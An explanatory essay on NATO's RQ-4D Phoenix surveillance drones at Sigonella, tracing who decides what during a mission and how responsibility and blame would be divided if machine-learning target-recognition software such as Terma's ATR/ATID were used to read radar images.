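# Machine learning in NATO's surveillance drones and the division of responsibility

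## What are NATO's surveillance drones, and who does what during a mission?

The RQ-4D Phoenix is an unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft that NATO uses to watch land and sea by radar. NATO's five Phoenixes fly from Sigonella, an air base near Catania in Sicily. They are part of a system called Alliance Ground Surveillance (AGS), which also includes the ground stations and data links. The unit that runs the system began in 2015 as the NATO AGS Force and became the NATO Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Force (NISRF) in September 2023. NATO (2025) attributes the change to the unit's wider job, which now includes analysing and passing on intelligence for the whole alliance as well as flying the aircraft.

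A Phoenix cannot fire at anything, but people act on what its radar picks up, so it matters who decided that a bright patch in a radar image was a tank, and who is responsible if it was a bus. Analysts have made that judgement so far, and machine learning could take over part of it. In machine learning, engineers make a program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect many images that people have already labelled "tank" or "bus", and a fitting procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels.

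### The aircraft and its radar

The Phoenix is NATO's version of the Global Hawk Block 40, which the American company Northrop Grumman builds for the US Air Force. It is large for a drone, with a wingspan of 39.8 metres and a body only 14.5 metres long, and it can weigh more than 14 tonnes at take-off. NATO gives its ceiling as 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres). The German armed forces (Bundeswehr) supply about a quarter of the unit's staff. According to their account, *The NATO ISR Force (NISRF) in Sigonella*, the Phoenix usually flies at about 15 kilometres, above general airline traffic, and can stay in the air for up to 30 hours.

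The RQ-4D's main sensor is a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected along the aircraft's path and works through cloud and at night. It can produce a still image of a single spot or a long strip of land, which The Drive's *Inside The NATO Alliance’s RQ-4D “Phoenix” Drone Operations* describes as photo-like. Another mode, ground moving target indication (GMTI), detects moving vehicles and follows them over a wide area. The two modes complement each other because GMTI does not show parked vehicles and a still image does not show where a convoy is heading.

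The radar's range is classified. In *NATO Force Completes First Operational Flight* (LaBossiere, 2020), Sergeant Jordan LaBossiere, a Canadian sensor operator with the force, mentions ranges of more than 200 kilometres. According to The Drive, some open sources suggest that performance falls off beyond 270 nautical miles, or 500 kilometres. This limit matters when the aircraft fly farther from what they are monitoring. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO's surveillance aircraft stopped flying over the country and moved to its borders and the Black Sea. The Drive judged that this probably made Russian troops around Kharkiv and in the Donbas much harder to monitor.

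On the ground, the system has its main base at Sigonella, plus mobile and transportable stations that can receive and process radar data near the troops who need it.

### One mission, from request to report

A mission starts with a request for information. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2025) distinguishes surveillance, the prolonged watching of a target, from reconnaissance, a quicker mission to answer one specific military question. With five aircraft and 32 member countries, NATO can't provide a flight for every request. Members' priorities also differ. In *Locating Responsibility in an Autonomous Military Technology*, a master's thesis from Aalborg University based on interviews and observation, Andersen and Olsen (2018) found that southern members were most interested in the Mediterranean, eastern members in Crimea and Russian movements, and Denmark in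 the Arctic.

The question of who settles such conflicts was still open when they did their fieldwork. A Danish officer with the force told them that it was still writing its procedure for who could assign it tasks and who could rank them. Since then, Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, has settled them with Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany. In *NATO’s new fleet of surveillance drones is deemed mission-ready* (Sprenger, 2021), a NATO spokesman said that SHAPE helps to determine the missions and Allied Air Command is in charge of planning and carrying them out. So the first decision, about what is worth looking at, is made well above Sigonella in the chain of command.

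The force does have some choice of its own. One of its divisions assigns tasks to different allies' reconnaissance units and decides which tasks the Phoenix should take, so that three countries do not watch the same place at the same time. The Flying Squadron does the detailed planning and, according to NISRF, also carries out and oversees the Phoenix missions. In 2021, flights still needed diplomatic clearance from the countries they crossed, so each of those governments had a say in the route.

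According to the Danish officer, the force's commander, an American general, then holds the "red card" in deciding whether the aircraft is fit to fly. The Italian authorities advise on airworthiness, but the commander is responsible if something is wrong with the aircraft.

Few people operate the aircraft itself during a flight. The first flight by an all-NATO crew left Sigonella on 4 June 2020 and lasted almost nine and a half hours. LaBossiere reports that a Canadian pilot flew the aircraft, two Canadian sensor operators took turns collecting the radar data, and a Canadian intelligence operator analysed the results. Maintenance and computer staff supported them. Andersen and Olsen count 11 military personnel directly involved in deploying one aircraft.

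The pilot sits at screens on the ground and works with a mouse and keyboard. Most of the route is a list of points that the aircraft follows automatically, so the pilot mainly makes decisions when something departs from the plan, such as an emergency, a change of route or a reason to circle. The job still requires a qualified pilot because the aircraft climbs and descends through airspace full of airliners. If the link fails, the Phoenix follows a programmed decision tree, which may send it along an alternative route or to an emergency landing site. The Danish officer regarded this as routine. On a flight from Europe to the United States, the gap in satellite coverage could last two or three hours, and the crew knew in advance what the aircraft would do. Engineers set every branch of this older kind of automation beforehand, so a pilot can learn the branches, but a program made by machine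 learning has no such list.

The sensor operator works next to the pilot, running the radar and collecting still images or movement data. Some of this collection is planned and some responds to events. If the crew notice something interesting, they can keep the aircraft circling over it. There is also a mission director, shown in a photograph in NISRF (2026) at a workstation with an analyst during an exercise flight. The title implies that the director is in charge of the whole mission, but the unit's public accounts do not list which decisions the director may make alone.

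The radar data travel by direct radio link or by satellite to Sigonella, where analysts start turning them into an intelligence report while the aircraft is still in the air. This work, called exploitation, involves at least two decisions that nobody earlier in the chain has made: what an object in the image is, and whether it is important enough to report now. Analysts forward potentially dangerous observations at once, but other observations can wait for a fuller look after landing. Software that recognises objects in radar images, which the Danish company Terma was already developing for maritime use in 2018, would be used at this stage.

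Some of the material goes out before a report is finished. Major General Phillip Stewart, then the force's commander, wrote in *Alliance Ground Surveillance Force* (2020) that in a crisis the unit could track movements over a large area and alert other NATO forces in real time, so that they could identify an unknown vehicle by sight. Checking the first sensor with a second in this way is a useful safeguard, but it requires somebody to be close enough to look.

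The force checks most products by fusion, which means combining the radar data with other sources. Analysts in its Fusion Branch draw on satellite images, intelligence reports, news media and social media posts. When a satellite image arrives, for example, staff can compare it with live data from a Phoenix. The final product is a secret document that contains observations, the analysts' interpretation and conclusions, and often a forecast. Because the document combines several people's judgements, an early mistake about what an object was can affect every judgement based on it.

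Whoever uses the report makes the last decision. That may be NATO's top commander in Europe, a general with troops in the field or a political leader. For example, Andersen and Olsen write that if the drone's data show that nobody uses a certain road, a commander may keep soldiers off it because the locals may be avoiding buried bombs. The analysts at Sigonella also support targeting, according to The Drive. In either case, the commander has no direct contact with the aircraft and acts on the analysts' interpretation of its data. Andersen and Olsen point out that even insiders don't understand every part of the system. A pilot may not know how the radar produces its results, though the engineers know this well.

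### Who owns, certifies and maintains the system

NATO planners first raised the idea of AGS in 1992. For some years they planned a mixed fleet of Airbus airliners and Global Hawks, but shrinking defence budgets led NATO to drop the airliners in 2007. Fifteen countries bought the remaining Global Hawk system: the United States, Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Czechia, Slovakia, Slovenia, the three Baltic states, Denmark, Norway and Luxembourg. The NATO Alliance Ground Surveillance Management Agency (NAGSMA), created for the purchase, signed the contract for them in May 2012. Northrop Grumman became prime contractor, with Airbus, Leonardo and Kongsberg as its main industrial partners.

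On 31 March 2022 the fifteen buyers completed the transfer of the whole system to all the allies and to the NATO Support and Procurement Agency (NSPA), which manages the programme now that the aircraft are in service. The allies had agreed in 2012 to share the cost of operating it. Britain and France would cover part of their share by providing their own surveillance aircraft. The force's Support Wing does the daily maintenance at Sigonella.

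The force's personnel come from the member countries' armed forces. The Bundeswehr counted about 460 people from 24 countries in 2025, more than 120 of them German. According to The Drive, the force had filled fewer than 400 of its 599 authorised posts in 2022.

The Directorate of Aeronautical Armaments and Airworthiness (DAAA), part of the Italian defence ministry, certified the drone's airworthiness. The manufacturer Northrop Grumman's *NATO Alliance Ground Surveillance (AGS)* names the DAAA as the responsible body, and The Aviationist's *NATO’s RQ-4D Global Hawk Remotely Piloted Aircraft Gets Military Type Certification* (2019) records that it presented the Military Type Certificate at a ceremony in Rome in October 2019. Andersen and Olsen's 2018 thesis, written before any certificate existed, said instead that ENAC, Italy's civil aviation authority, was handling the certification. The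 confusion may have arisen from ENAC's other work on these aircraft. It was involved in preparing the NATO drone's radio callsign, "MAGMA", and had earlier dealt with the navigation of the American Global Hawks at Sigonella through Italian airspace, as Avionews' *Italian Enac and AMI sign agreement for navigation of remotely-piloted aircraft* reported. Under article 745 of Italy's navigation code, cited in the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Recognition Between National Military Airworthiness Authorities* (2024), the defence ministry certifies and registers military aircraft.

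The airworthiness certificate covers only part of the system. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *NATO AGS RQ-4D Air Segment and Pilot Trainer Configuration Control* (2017) applies it to the aircraft and the equipment that commands and controls it, and defines airworthiness as the ability to operate without significant hazard to crew, passengers or third parties. The certificate does not cover whether an analyst has read an image correctly, so it is evidence that a Phoenix is safe to fly but not that a report based on its radar is true.

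The rules for faults in the aircraft specify exactly who must act and by when. If a fault seems to pose an immediate danger, the force must quarantine the affected aircraft or equipment. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Instructions for Compiling, Sending and Managing Occurrence Reports* (2018) then gives the force's Accountable Manager, or the company responsible for the design, 24 hours to file a report. The design company has three working days to propose a remedy or, if it can't, to give a date for one. The DAAA must say whether it wants an investigation within five working days of receiving the report, and only the DAAA can close the case.

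### The force in 2026

Stewart expected the force to reach full operational capability, the point at which NATO declares a unit complete, by 2022. It reached the first stage, initial operational capability, in February 2021, but was still working towards full capability in June 2026. The remaining work included a new Mission Operations Support Center at Sigonella. In January 2026, NISRF's *From Infrastructure to Operations* (2026) reported that the centre had passed its security accreditation and was being tested while crews worked in temporary quarters. By mid-June the centre was supporting real missions, though the move was still under way.

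That spring and summer, the force also flew from Norway for the first time and then from Finland, to support NATO exercises and Eastern Sentry, an alliance activity. The pilots, sensor operators and analysts continued to work from Sigonella. NISRF (2026) reports a total of about 180 flight hours and more than 500 intelligence products, or nearly three products per flight hour. Some of these products may not have come from the drones' own radar, but the ratio suggests how much reading and writing a single flight can create for the analysts.

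NATO may acquire more aircraft. *MQ-4C Triton aircraft sought for NATO fleet from Northrop Grumman* (Taylor, 2026) reports that four countries signed a letter of intent in July to pursue buying the MQ-4C Triton, a maritime relative of the Phoenix. On 17 November, one of the five existing Phoenix aircraft landed at Sigonella after almost 22 hours in the air. It had flown most of the way with its public tracking signal off, and RagusaNews, in *La missione record da Sigonella del drone NATO*, could only guess that it had been monitoring the Black Sea.

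## Who is responsible for what before machine learning is added?

The most detailed study of responsibility in Alliance Ground Surveillance is still Andersen and Olsen's 2018 Aalborg thesis. They asked which people, organisations and machines make up the system, and how a partly autonomous aircraft changes who is responsible for what. They concluded that such technology makes it harder to tell who is responsible. This is plausible, but they state it more strongly than their evidence supports.

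### The Aalborg study

The two students worked on the project for about four months. They took part in the discussion at a workshop on military technology at the Royal Danish Defence College and interviewed some of the participants. Most of their quotes come from the Danish officer mentioned above, a pilot serving with the force, and from Michael Linden-Vørnle, an astrophysicist at the Technical University of Denmark. Linden-Vørnle takes part in discussions at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards.

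They used two theories to organise this material. Actor-network theory treats both people and objects as "actors" and traces how each affects the others. Postphenomenology studies how a device changes what its user can perceive and do. For example, a pilot on board an aircraft hears the engines and feels the airframe shake, while a Phoenix pilot reads numbers off a screen.

The study has serious limits, most of which Andersen and Olsen admit. They never visited Sigonella or watched a crew at work. NATO's own aircraft had not arrived, so they filled gaps with the American history of the Global Hawk. Much of the subject was classified, including any record of malfunctions. They also sent interviewees their quotations for approval before handing in the thesis, which is reasonable with military staff but gave interviewees a chance to soften their remarks. The officer implied that mistakes would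 not happen, and Andersen and Olsen could not check this.

### What "responsible" can mean

Andersen and Olsen take their definitions from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, who distinguishes five senses of responsibility. Suppose a Phoenix crashes in a farmer's field. Accountability is the duty to explain the crash. Blameworthiness means deserving blame for it, as a mechanic who skipped an inspection might. Liability is the duty to put things right, for instance by paying the farmer.

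Those three senses apply to something that has already happened, and the other two are forward-looking. One is an obligation, such as the one somebody had before the flight to make sure the aircraft was sound. The other is a virtue, meaning a person's readiness to take on such obligations and use judgement about them. A mechanic with this virtue reports an odd noise even if no checklist mentions it.

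A reasonable suspicion that a person had control over their actions is enough to make them accountable, but they are to blame only if they really had it. *Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) gives the example of suddenly slapping the person you are talking to. That person can fairly ask you why, because it looks as if you controlled your hand. If you show that a seizure moved it, you have given your account and nobody should blame you, but the question was still fair. Philosophers disagree about whether a person is liable for compensation only if they are to blame, or whether causing the damage can be enough.

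Blame depends on five conditions, which Andersen and Olsen also take from van de Poel:

- **Capacity:** the person is able to act responsibly at all, which philosophers usually deny of small children and of machines.
- **Causality:** the person's conduct contributed to the outcome.
- **Knowledge:** the person knew, or should have known, what the conduct could lead to.
- **Freedom:** nobody and nothing forced the person to do it.
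- **Wrongdoing:** the conduct was wrong by some defensible moral standard.

A mechanic who skips an inspection to get home early probably meets all five conditions. If a superior threatened the mechanic into skipping it, the freedom condition is in doubt. If the manual wrongly listed the part as maintenance-free, the knowledge condition fails, and whoever wrote the manual becomes the next candidate for blame. But ignorance is not always an excuse, since a mechanic who never opened the manual could have known better.

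When many people contribute to a harm, each of them may fail at least one condition for responsibility. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. A later book by van de Poel and others defines it more exactly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible. In Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, van de Poel gives the example of a football team that loses a match. We may hold the team responsible without holding any one player responsible.

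Andersen and Olsen use the term more loosely, for any large network in which it is difficult to find the responsible person. A network can fit this definition but not the stricter one, because someone may be responsible even if they are hard to find, just as a burglary has a burglar even if a detective has great difficulty finding him.

### The commander answers for everything

Armed forces get around the difficulty by deciding beforehand who will answer for the outcome. Andersen and Olsen call this "normative military responsibility". They quote two US Army officers, Joe Doty and Chuck Doty, who wrote that a commander "can delegate authority but not responsibility". A commander who lets a captain or a pilot make a decision still has to answer for how it turns out. The Military Leader's *Commander-Centric Leadership* quotes the corresponding US Army regulation, under which commanders are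 responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do".

The Danish officer described a similar arrangement at Sigonella. While a Phoenix is in the air, the person "at the steering wheel" is responsible for it, and the general with the "red card" is responsible for its airworthiness. This is one officer's account of a force that was still writing its procedures, and the written versions of the rule that the thesis cites are American. A NATO unit under an American general probably works in much the same way, but the thesis does not quote a NATO regulation on the point.

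The rule determines who is accountable before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't determine who is to blame. Suppose an engine part breaks in flight because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. The general must still explain the loss, having let the aircraft fly. But the general could not have known about the flaw, so the knowledge condition isn't met and blame would be unfair. If a technician had warned that the part was cracked and the general had sent the aircraft up anyway, the general would be both accountable and blameworthy. The general holds the same position in both cases, so we can't decide who deserves blame from position alone.

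The two are harder to keep apart in practice, because accountability can end a career. After instructors at an American training base committed sexual misconduct, the US Air Force relieved two commanders and took administrative action against six more. Richard (2013), a military lawyer, explains the case in *With great authority comes great accountability* and begins by asking why a leader should be penalised for a follower's crime. One possible answer is that the office carries the risk, and another is that the leader personally did something wrong. The Military Leader gives the second kind of answer about nine Air Force commanders who lost their posts over cheating by subordinates. It argues that the commanders' own decisions had created a climate in which officers felt pressure to cheat. Blaming the commanders in this way requires evidence about what each of them did.

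International law is narrower than the general rule that a commander answers for everything, because it also considers what the commander knew. According to the British Army's *Mission Command and Command Responsibility*, customary law makes commanders responsible for subordinates' unlawful acts if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act.

Andersen and Olsen warn that, in practice, the command rule could cause the organisation to miss a chance to correct a bad design. Attention may go straight to the commander, whose only connection to the fault may be having been in command. They concede that the force would also investigate the actual cause, and they call the rule a workable solution for this system because it ignores how complicated the network is.

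### Two or three hours without a link

Of the cases in the thesis, losing the satellite link over the Atlantic is the hardest for the command rule and for assigning blame, because the aircraft then follows its decision tree on its own. A timer runs on its instruments, and the crew know roughly when contact will return. In the most extreme branch of the tree, which the Danish officer thought almost unthinkable, an aircraft that cannot reach any landing site erases its data and dives into the ground, if possible at a point planners chose beforehand.

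Northrop Grumman listed the Global Hawk among its autonomous systems, while NATO staff preferred the term "remotely piloted aircraft". The officer called it "more automatic than autonomous". An automatic system follows steps that engineers have fixed in advance, however many branches there are. In the strongest sense of the word, an autonomous system adapts and learns, so it can respond in ways that nobody specified. An ICAO working group distinguished the two by predictability, describing automatic systems as predictable and autonomous ones as unpredictable. Linden-Vørnle challenged this distinction by asking the group how predictable pilots are, given that some have flown into mountainsides. His point was that aviation already trusts human pilots, who are somewhat unpredictable, after selection, training and regular medical checks.

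A second set of terms describes what a person can do about the machine's actions. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without their approval, "on the loop" if they watch and can step in, and "out of the loop" if they have no control or contact. The Phoenix pilot is normally on the loop during a flight, but out of the loop when the link drops. Andersen and Olsen say so in their discussion, but their conclusion describes the human as "on the loop" and still able to affect the aircraft, which cannot be true of those two or three hours.

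They also tend to treat "out of the loop" and "truly autonomous" as the same thing, but the first is about whether a person can stop the machine and the second is about how the machine arrives at its output. Both matter for responsibility. When the link is lost, nobody can intervene, but the drone still follows steps that engineers wrote, as an unattended washing machine does. Conversely, a program that has learned from examples can be set up so that a person must approve every answer it gives.

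Suppose the aircraft does something harmful during the gap, such as following its alternative route into airspace that has just been closed. Under the command rule, the commander has to account for it. To decide who is to blame, Andersen and Olsen ask whether the designers should have programmed the aircraft better, whether the commander should have launched a flight with a known gap in coverage, and whether the pilot gave up control too easily. The drone cannot share responsibility, because it lacks the capacity to act responsibly. At one point Andersen and Olsen describe responsibility as shared between the drone, the designers, the pilot and the commander, but they later say that the technology is not the responsible actor.

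Van de Poel and Sand offer a better way to work through the case. They use the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of what it takes to "see to it" that something happens. You have to satisfy yourself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that it is still working, and step in if it isn't, but you don't have to guarantee the result. The director of a bus company, for instance, has to hire qualified drivers and have the buses inspected, but has not failed if a storm causes an accident.

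A Phoenix pilot with a working link can do all of this. During the gap the pilot can neither check nor step in, so most of the obligation has to be met before the link drops. Someone must have confirmed that the stored route was up to date and that the branches covered the likely emergencies, and someone must have judged the remaining risk acceptable. The pilot's inability to act excuses what happens during the gap, but not careless preparation. If the route file was out of date because a planner did not update it, the planner is the first candidate for blame. If the authorities closed the airspace ten minutes after contact ended and nobody could have expected it, there may be no one to blame.

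### What two crashes show

Andersen and Olsen had no NATO accident to test their ideas on, but the US Air Force has investigated several accidents. One, on 6 August 2021, involved a Global Hawk Block 40, the variant the Phoenix is based on. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, the aircraft had been flying for nearly 14 hours when the ground workstations locked up. It then headed for its base in North Dakota on a pre-programmed route.

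According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the pilot was supposed to cut the ground link before the aircraft reached the start of its approach, but did not. The aircraft therefore failed to descend as planned and switched to its programmed route for a missed approach. A second pilot and an instructor then made contact with it from the station that handles take-offs and landings. The second pilot was slow to set up the workstation and, instead of commanding a new route, sent an altitude override that left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high. Neither the second pilot nor the instructor noticed this or knew that the missed-approach logic required a new route at that stage. The aircraft overshot the base and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles north of the runway, but nobody was hurt.

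The president of the investigation board named two causes: the second pilot's wrong commands and the instructor's failure to correct them. The first pilot's departure from procedure and the workstation lockup were contributing factors. The pilot had requested several detailed status reports within a minute, which no documented procedure addressed. The board did not establish for certain what caused the lockup.

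Investigators could therefore say who had done what, even with several people and a pre-programmed flight path involved. That established cause, but not blame. The second pilot and the instructor clearly had the capacity to act responsibly and contributed to the crash, but it is doubtful whether they met the knowledge condition for blame. Their ignorance is a poor excuse if their training covered the missed-approach logic, but if it did not, some of the blame moves to whoever designed the training. Blame for the missing procedure is even harder to assign, because Air Combat Command's summary names no person or office that should have written it. The crash also complicates the ICAO group's distinction, because the aircraft followed fixed rules and still surprised its crew, who did not know them.

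The other crash happened in Afghanistan on 20 August 2011, when a controller in California lost every data link with a Global Hawk that was relaying communications. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that the controller followed the proper procedures but could not regain contact, and that investigators found no clear cause. Nobody could assign blame, but this does not establish a problem of many hands, because one person's mistake might have caused the crash without leaving evidence. The obvious difference from the North Dakota crash is how much investigators could reconstruct afterwards, which may have had little to do with the number of people involved.

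### Does more technology make blame harder to place?

Andersen and Olsen think that it does, because autonomous technology needs many people and organisations to keep it running and because each piece of technology influences the people who use it. A proper test would compare the Phoenix with a crewed reconnaissance aircraft or trace a number of errors through both, but they do neither. They count the people who deploy one Phoenix but give no figure for a crewed aircraft, which also has designers, certifiers, mechanics, planners and commanders behind it.

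Some of the thesis's findings are evidence against this. Andersen and Olsen judge that the Phoenix pilot still meets all five conditions for responsibility, and that an analyst's job is much the same whether or not the aircraft has a pilot on board. They find few dangerous hidden influences in the design, although they say elsewhere that they would have needed to watch crews at work to detect such influences.

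The thesis's map of the network shows that responsibility is divided. Northrop Grumman is responsible for the design, the Italian authorities for certifying the aircraft, the general for letting it fly and the pilot for supervising it. The officials who buy such a system must also make sure that it does not push its users towards wrongdoing. Braham and van Hees, two philosophers who work on collective responsibility, would call this fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They contrast it with a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible, and treat both as aspects of the problem of many hands. The thesis provides good evidence of fragmentation but no evidence of a void.

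Blame also does not disappear just because several people contributed. Van de Poel and Sand describe a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. Each person can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned anyway, yet it seems wrong to let all of them off. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that, to hold one of them responsible, it may be enough that this person's dose would have made the difference under some combination of the others' actions. By the same reasoning, if two officers both sign off a flight plan without reading it, neither can escape blame by pointing out that the other would have signed anyway.

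The most convincing part of the thesis's argument is that as the technology becomes more complex, specialists who know only their own part can foresee less of what the whole will do, so "I could not have known" becomes a fair excuse more often. The crash in North Dakota fits this argument, but it also shows that investigators can sometimes overcome the difficulty if they have good records and a reason to look. Everybody notices a crash, but if an analyst mistakes a bus for a tank, the mistake may never come to light, and then nobody will ask who was responsible.

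## Is machine learning still a prospect, or is it already installed?

In April 2018 the Danish officer with the force told Andersen and Olsen about software that might one day do part of the analysts' work. The officer said Terma was developing it for use at sea, and that there was also a lot of interest in tanks. The software would pick out its first 300 targets and operators would check them. After that it might report 37 "C72" tanks in an area (presumably a slip for the T-72, a Soviet design) and give likelihoods, such as 86% for a tank and 14% for a bus. The officer's figures were illustrative, and the percentages would be the program's own confidence scores rather than measured accuracy.

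Andersen and Olsen treated machine learning as a future scenario, but NATO had ordered something very like the milder of their two versions about eighteen months before the interview. In that version, the software highlights parts of an image and the analyst can follow or ignore the suggestion. In the stronger version, the software's analysis is too complicated for people to follow and the machine acts on it, pushing the analyst out of the loop. They called this "science fiction", which was fair in 2018.

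### The contract and the installation

Terma (2016) announced the order on 21 September 2016. The customer was NAGSMA, the agency that also bought the drones. For 15.1 million euros, Terma would install a system at Sigonella by 2019 to help operators interpret the Global Hawk's SAR images. The system, called Automatic Target Recognition/Automatic Target Identification (ATR/ATID), finds objects in radar images and assigns them a class, such as "tank", or a more exact type, such as "T-72". In Terma's press release, NAGSMA's general manager, Jim Edge, described it as one of SHAPE's top operational requirements. If that is accurate, the demand came from NATO's military headquarters.

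Terma had already worked with two departments of the Technical University of Denmark to build a database of SAR images for developing the software. The announcement does not include how many images there were, what they showed or which radar took them. Those details would be useful because a machine-learning program depends heavily on the examples it learns from.

In 2019 Terma announced that the system had passed "Formal Verification and Security Accreditation" and was at Sigonella. Shephard Media's *NATO AGS Terma system verified* dates the announcement to 17 June, almost a year before the first all-NATO crew flew a Phoenix from the base. Verification in a contract like this usually means checking that the product meets the buyer's written requirements, and security accreditation means that it may handle classified data. Outsiders can't learn from either how often the software mistakes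 a bus for a tank, because Terma published no error rate and NAGSMA did not publish the rate it had asked for.

So Andersen and Olsen were right that nobody at Sigonella was using the software in the spring of 2018, but NATO had already decided to buy it. This matters for their argument about the obligations of officials who buy such technology, because for the recognition software those obligations applied between 2016 and 2019, while officials were writing the requirements and planning the tests. At that time, one could have asked particular people at NAGSMA and SHAPE how many false tank detections they would accept.

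### Was the integration ever finished?

In 2019 Terma said that one step remained, the complete integration of its software into the AGS core system, and expected to finish it by the end of 2020. NAGSMA's accounts for 2021, which form part of NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the Audit of 2021 Financial Statements* (2022), show that Terma missed that date by at least a year. The accounts describe the state of the software in more detail than any of Terma's press releases.

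According to the accounts, the software ran as a "stand-alone" installation in the area where analysts process the radar data and write their reports. It came with a reduced version of the platform used in the main operations centre. In November 2021 NAGSMA handed the software over to the AGS Support Partnership, the group of countries whose executive body is NSPA, NATO's procurement agency. NAGSMA also amended Terma's contract twice, once so that the force could call on the company for support and again, for reasons not given in the accounts, to rebuild the installation on new hardware.

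Connecting the software to the operations centre and the transportable ground stations was a separate job, which NAGSMA had given to Leonardo, the Italian company that supported those parts of the system, with help from Terma. The accounts NAGSMA submitted in March 2022 list the job as still pending and do not include it among the main activities planned for that year. The auditors' approval of the accounts is not evidence that the software worked, because they were checking how NAGSMA had recorded and spent its money.

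Whether a system is stand-alone or integrated could matter a good deal to an analyst. With a stand-alone system, the analyst probably has to choose each time to run an image through the software, then copy the result into a report. An integrated system could mark every incoming image before anybody has looked at it, and analysts could come to see images that way as a matter of course. This is an inference, because the accounts do not describe the screens.

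It is not publicly known whether Leonardo finished the job. NAGSMA, the agency that ordered and accepted the software, closed at the end of March 2022, and an office of liquidators took over its unfinished contracts. According to NATO (2026), that office was to send all of NAGSMA's records to the NATO Archives and closed at the end of 2023. NSPA holds the system on NATO's behalf, but anyone who wants to know what the software had to achieve in its tests would probably have to start in the archives.

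There is some indirect evidence that analysts use the software. NAGSMA would hardly have paid for on-call support and new hardware unless the force intended to run it, and in 2026 Terma still described itself as a supplier of recognition models to AGS. But when NISRF published an account of its new operations centre in June 2026, with a photograph of analysts processing raw data from a Phoenix, it did not mention recognition software. Installing the centre's ground equipment would have been a good opportunity to connect Terma's system, but NISRF does not say whether anyone did. A short publicity article can easily omit such a detail, and the force may also not want Russia to know which tools its analysts have.

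Most likely, the software is at Sigonella and analysts use it at least some of the time. There is no public information about how often they use it, on which images or with what results.

### What NATO and Terma announced in 2026

The maritime MQ-4C Tritons covered by July's letter of intent would bring in much more data. Northrop Grumman would build the aircraft, and European companies would supply parts of the ground station and the data processing, according to a Northrop Grumman press release published in Seapower Magazine as *NATO Signals Intent to Expand Maritime ISR Capability* (2026). The Triton would supplement the Phoenix.

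Some reports make the plan sound more settled than it is. A caption in Kaiserslautern American's *Supporting allied capabilities* says the allies announced the "procurement" of up to five Tritons, but a letter of intent is not an order. Nordic Defence Sector explains that NATO uses such letters as the first step in a multinational project, and that the countries normally sign a memorandum of understanding before they start to carry it out. The manufacturers were at a similarly early stage. According to Military Embedded Systems' *MQ-4C Triton uncrewed aircraft proposed for NATO surveillance fleet*, Northrop Grumman and Airbus had signed a memorandum to explore adding the Triton to the force.

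Terma presents its plans as part of a wider programme, AGS Expansion, which Denmark joined by signing a letter of intent at the same industry forum in Ankara. *Terma contributes to building NATO's future operational intelligence architecture*, the company's statement in EDR Magazine, names Northrop Grumman, Airbus, Kongsberg and Insta as partners. The programme is supposed to extend surveillance over the Arctic and the Baltic Sea. It would also introduce a "platform-agnostic" architecture, in which the same ground system could take in data from ships, ground sensors, different kinds of aircraft and eventually satellites.

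Terma states that it now supplies AI models for recognition and identification, and that in the future it will supply "AI training capabilities", tools with which NATO and its members could develop the models further and adapt them to their own needs. Another passage of the same statement describes the training tools in the present tense. Nordic Defence Sector understood that Terma had yet to develop them, which fits the first passage, the more specific of the two. If so, Terma or its partners presumably still do most of the training. Once users can retrain a model, they share in causing its mistakes, which makes blame harder to assign.

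The Danish officer's description from 2018 can be read in two ways. Operators may check 300 examples while engineers are still making the program, which then stays fixed until the next update. Or the program may keep learning in service, adjusting itself whenever an operator confirms or rejects an answer, in which case it would soon differ from the version the buyer tested in 2019. Nothing Terma or NATO has published shows that the system at Sigonella keeps learning in service, and the plan for separate training tools suggests that it does not.

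All of this comes from vendors, and Terma gives no figures on speed or accuracy to support its claim that its software supports "faster, better informed" decisions. Still, the expansion gives NATO a reason to want more automation. Five Tritons would double its fleet of large surveillance drones, and the announcements do not mention additional analysts to read what they collect.

### Maven and SINBAD

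NATO is also introducing AI for the people who read intelligence reports. In 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Maven combines information from many of NATO's systems, shows it on a common map and lets staff run applications and AI models on it. It does not collect data itself.

Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the system became fully operational on 22 June and is cleared to run on classified networks during both exercises and real missions. NATO staff and suppliers built more than 50 applications for it in 2025. It supports several AI models, including some from Meta and the French company Mistral AI.

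Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, explained the design in NITECH, a magazine about NATO's digital technology. One part is a shared vocabulary. If one database lists a "jet" and another an "air platform", the vocabulary has to define a jet as a type of air platform before the software can combine the entries. Another part is a record of where each piece of information came from, who or what processed it and when it changed. David argues that commanders can use this record to check the data behind an AI recommendation. He is responsible for the programme's success and praises it highly, so the article is better evidence of what NATO intends than of how well the record works in practice.

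Neither David nor Rozouvan names AGS or the Phoenix as a source for Maven. Something from Sigonella very probably reaches it, since the Bundeswehr reports that the analysts' work goes directly into NATO's decision-making and Maven is meant to support the same decisions. It most likely arrives as finished reports, while the raw radar data stays at Sigonella, but no public source confirms either point. If a report relied on a wrong answer from Terma's software without mentioning the software, a commander using Maven's record could trace the error only as far as the analyst at Sigonella.

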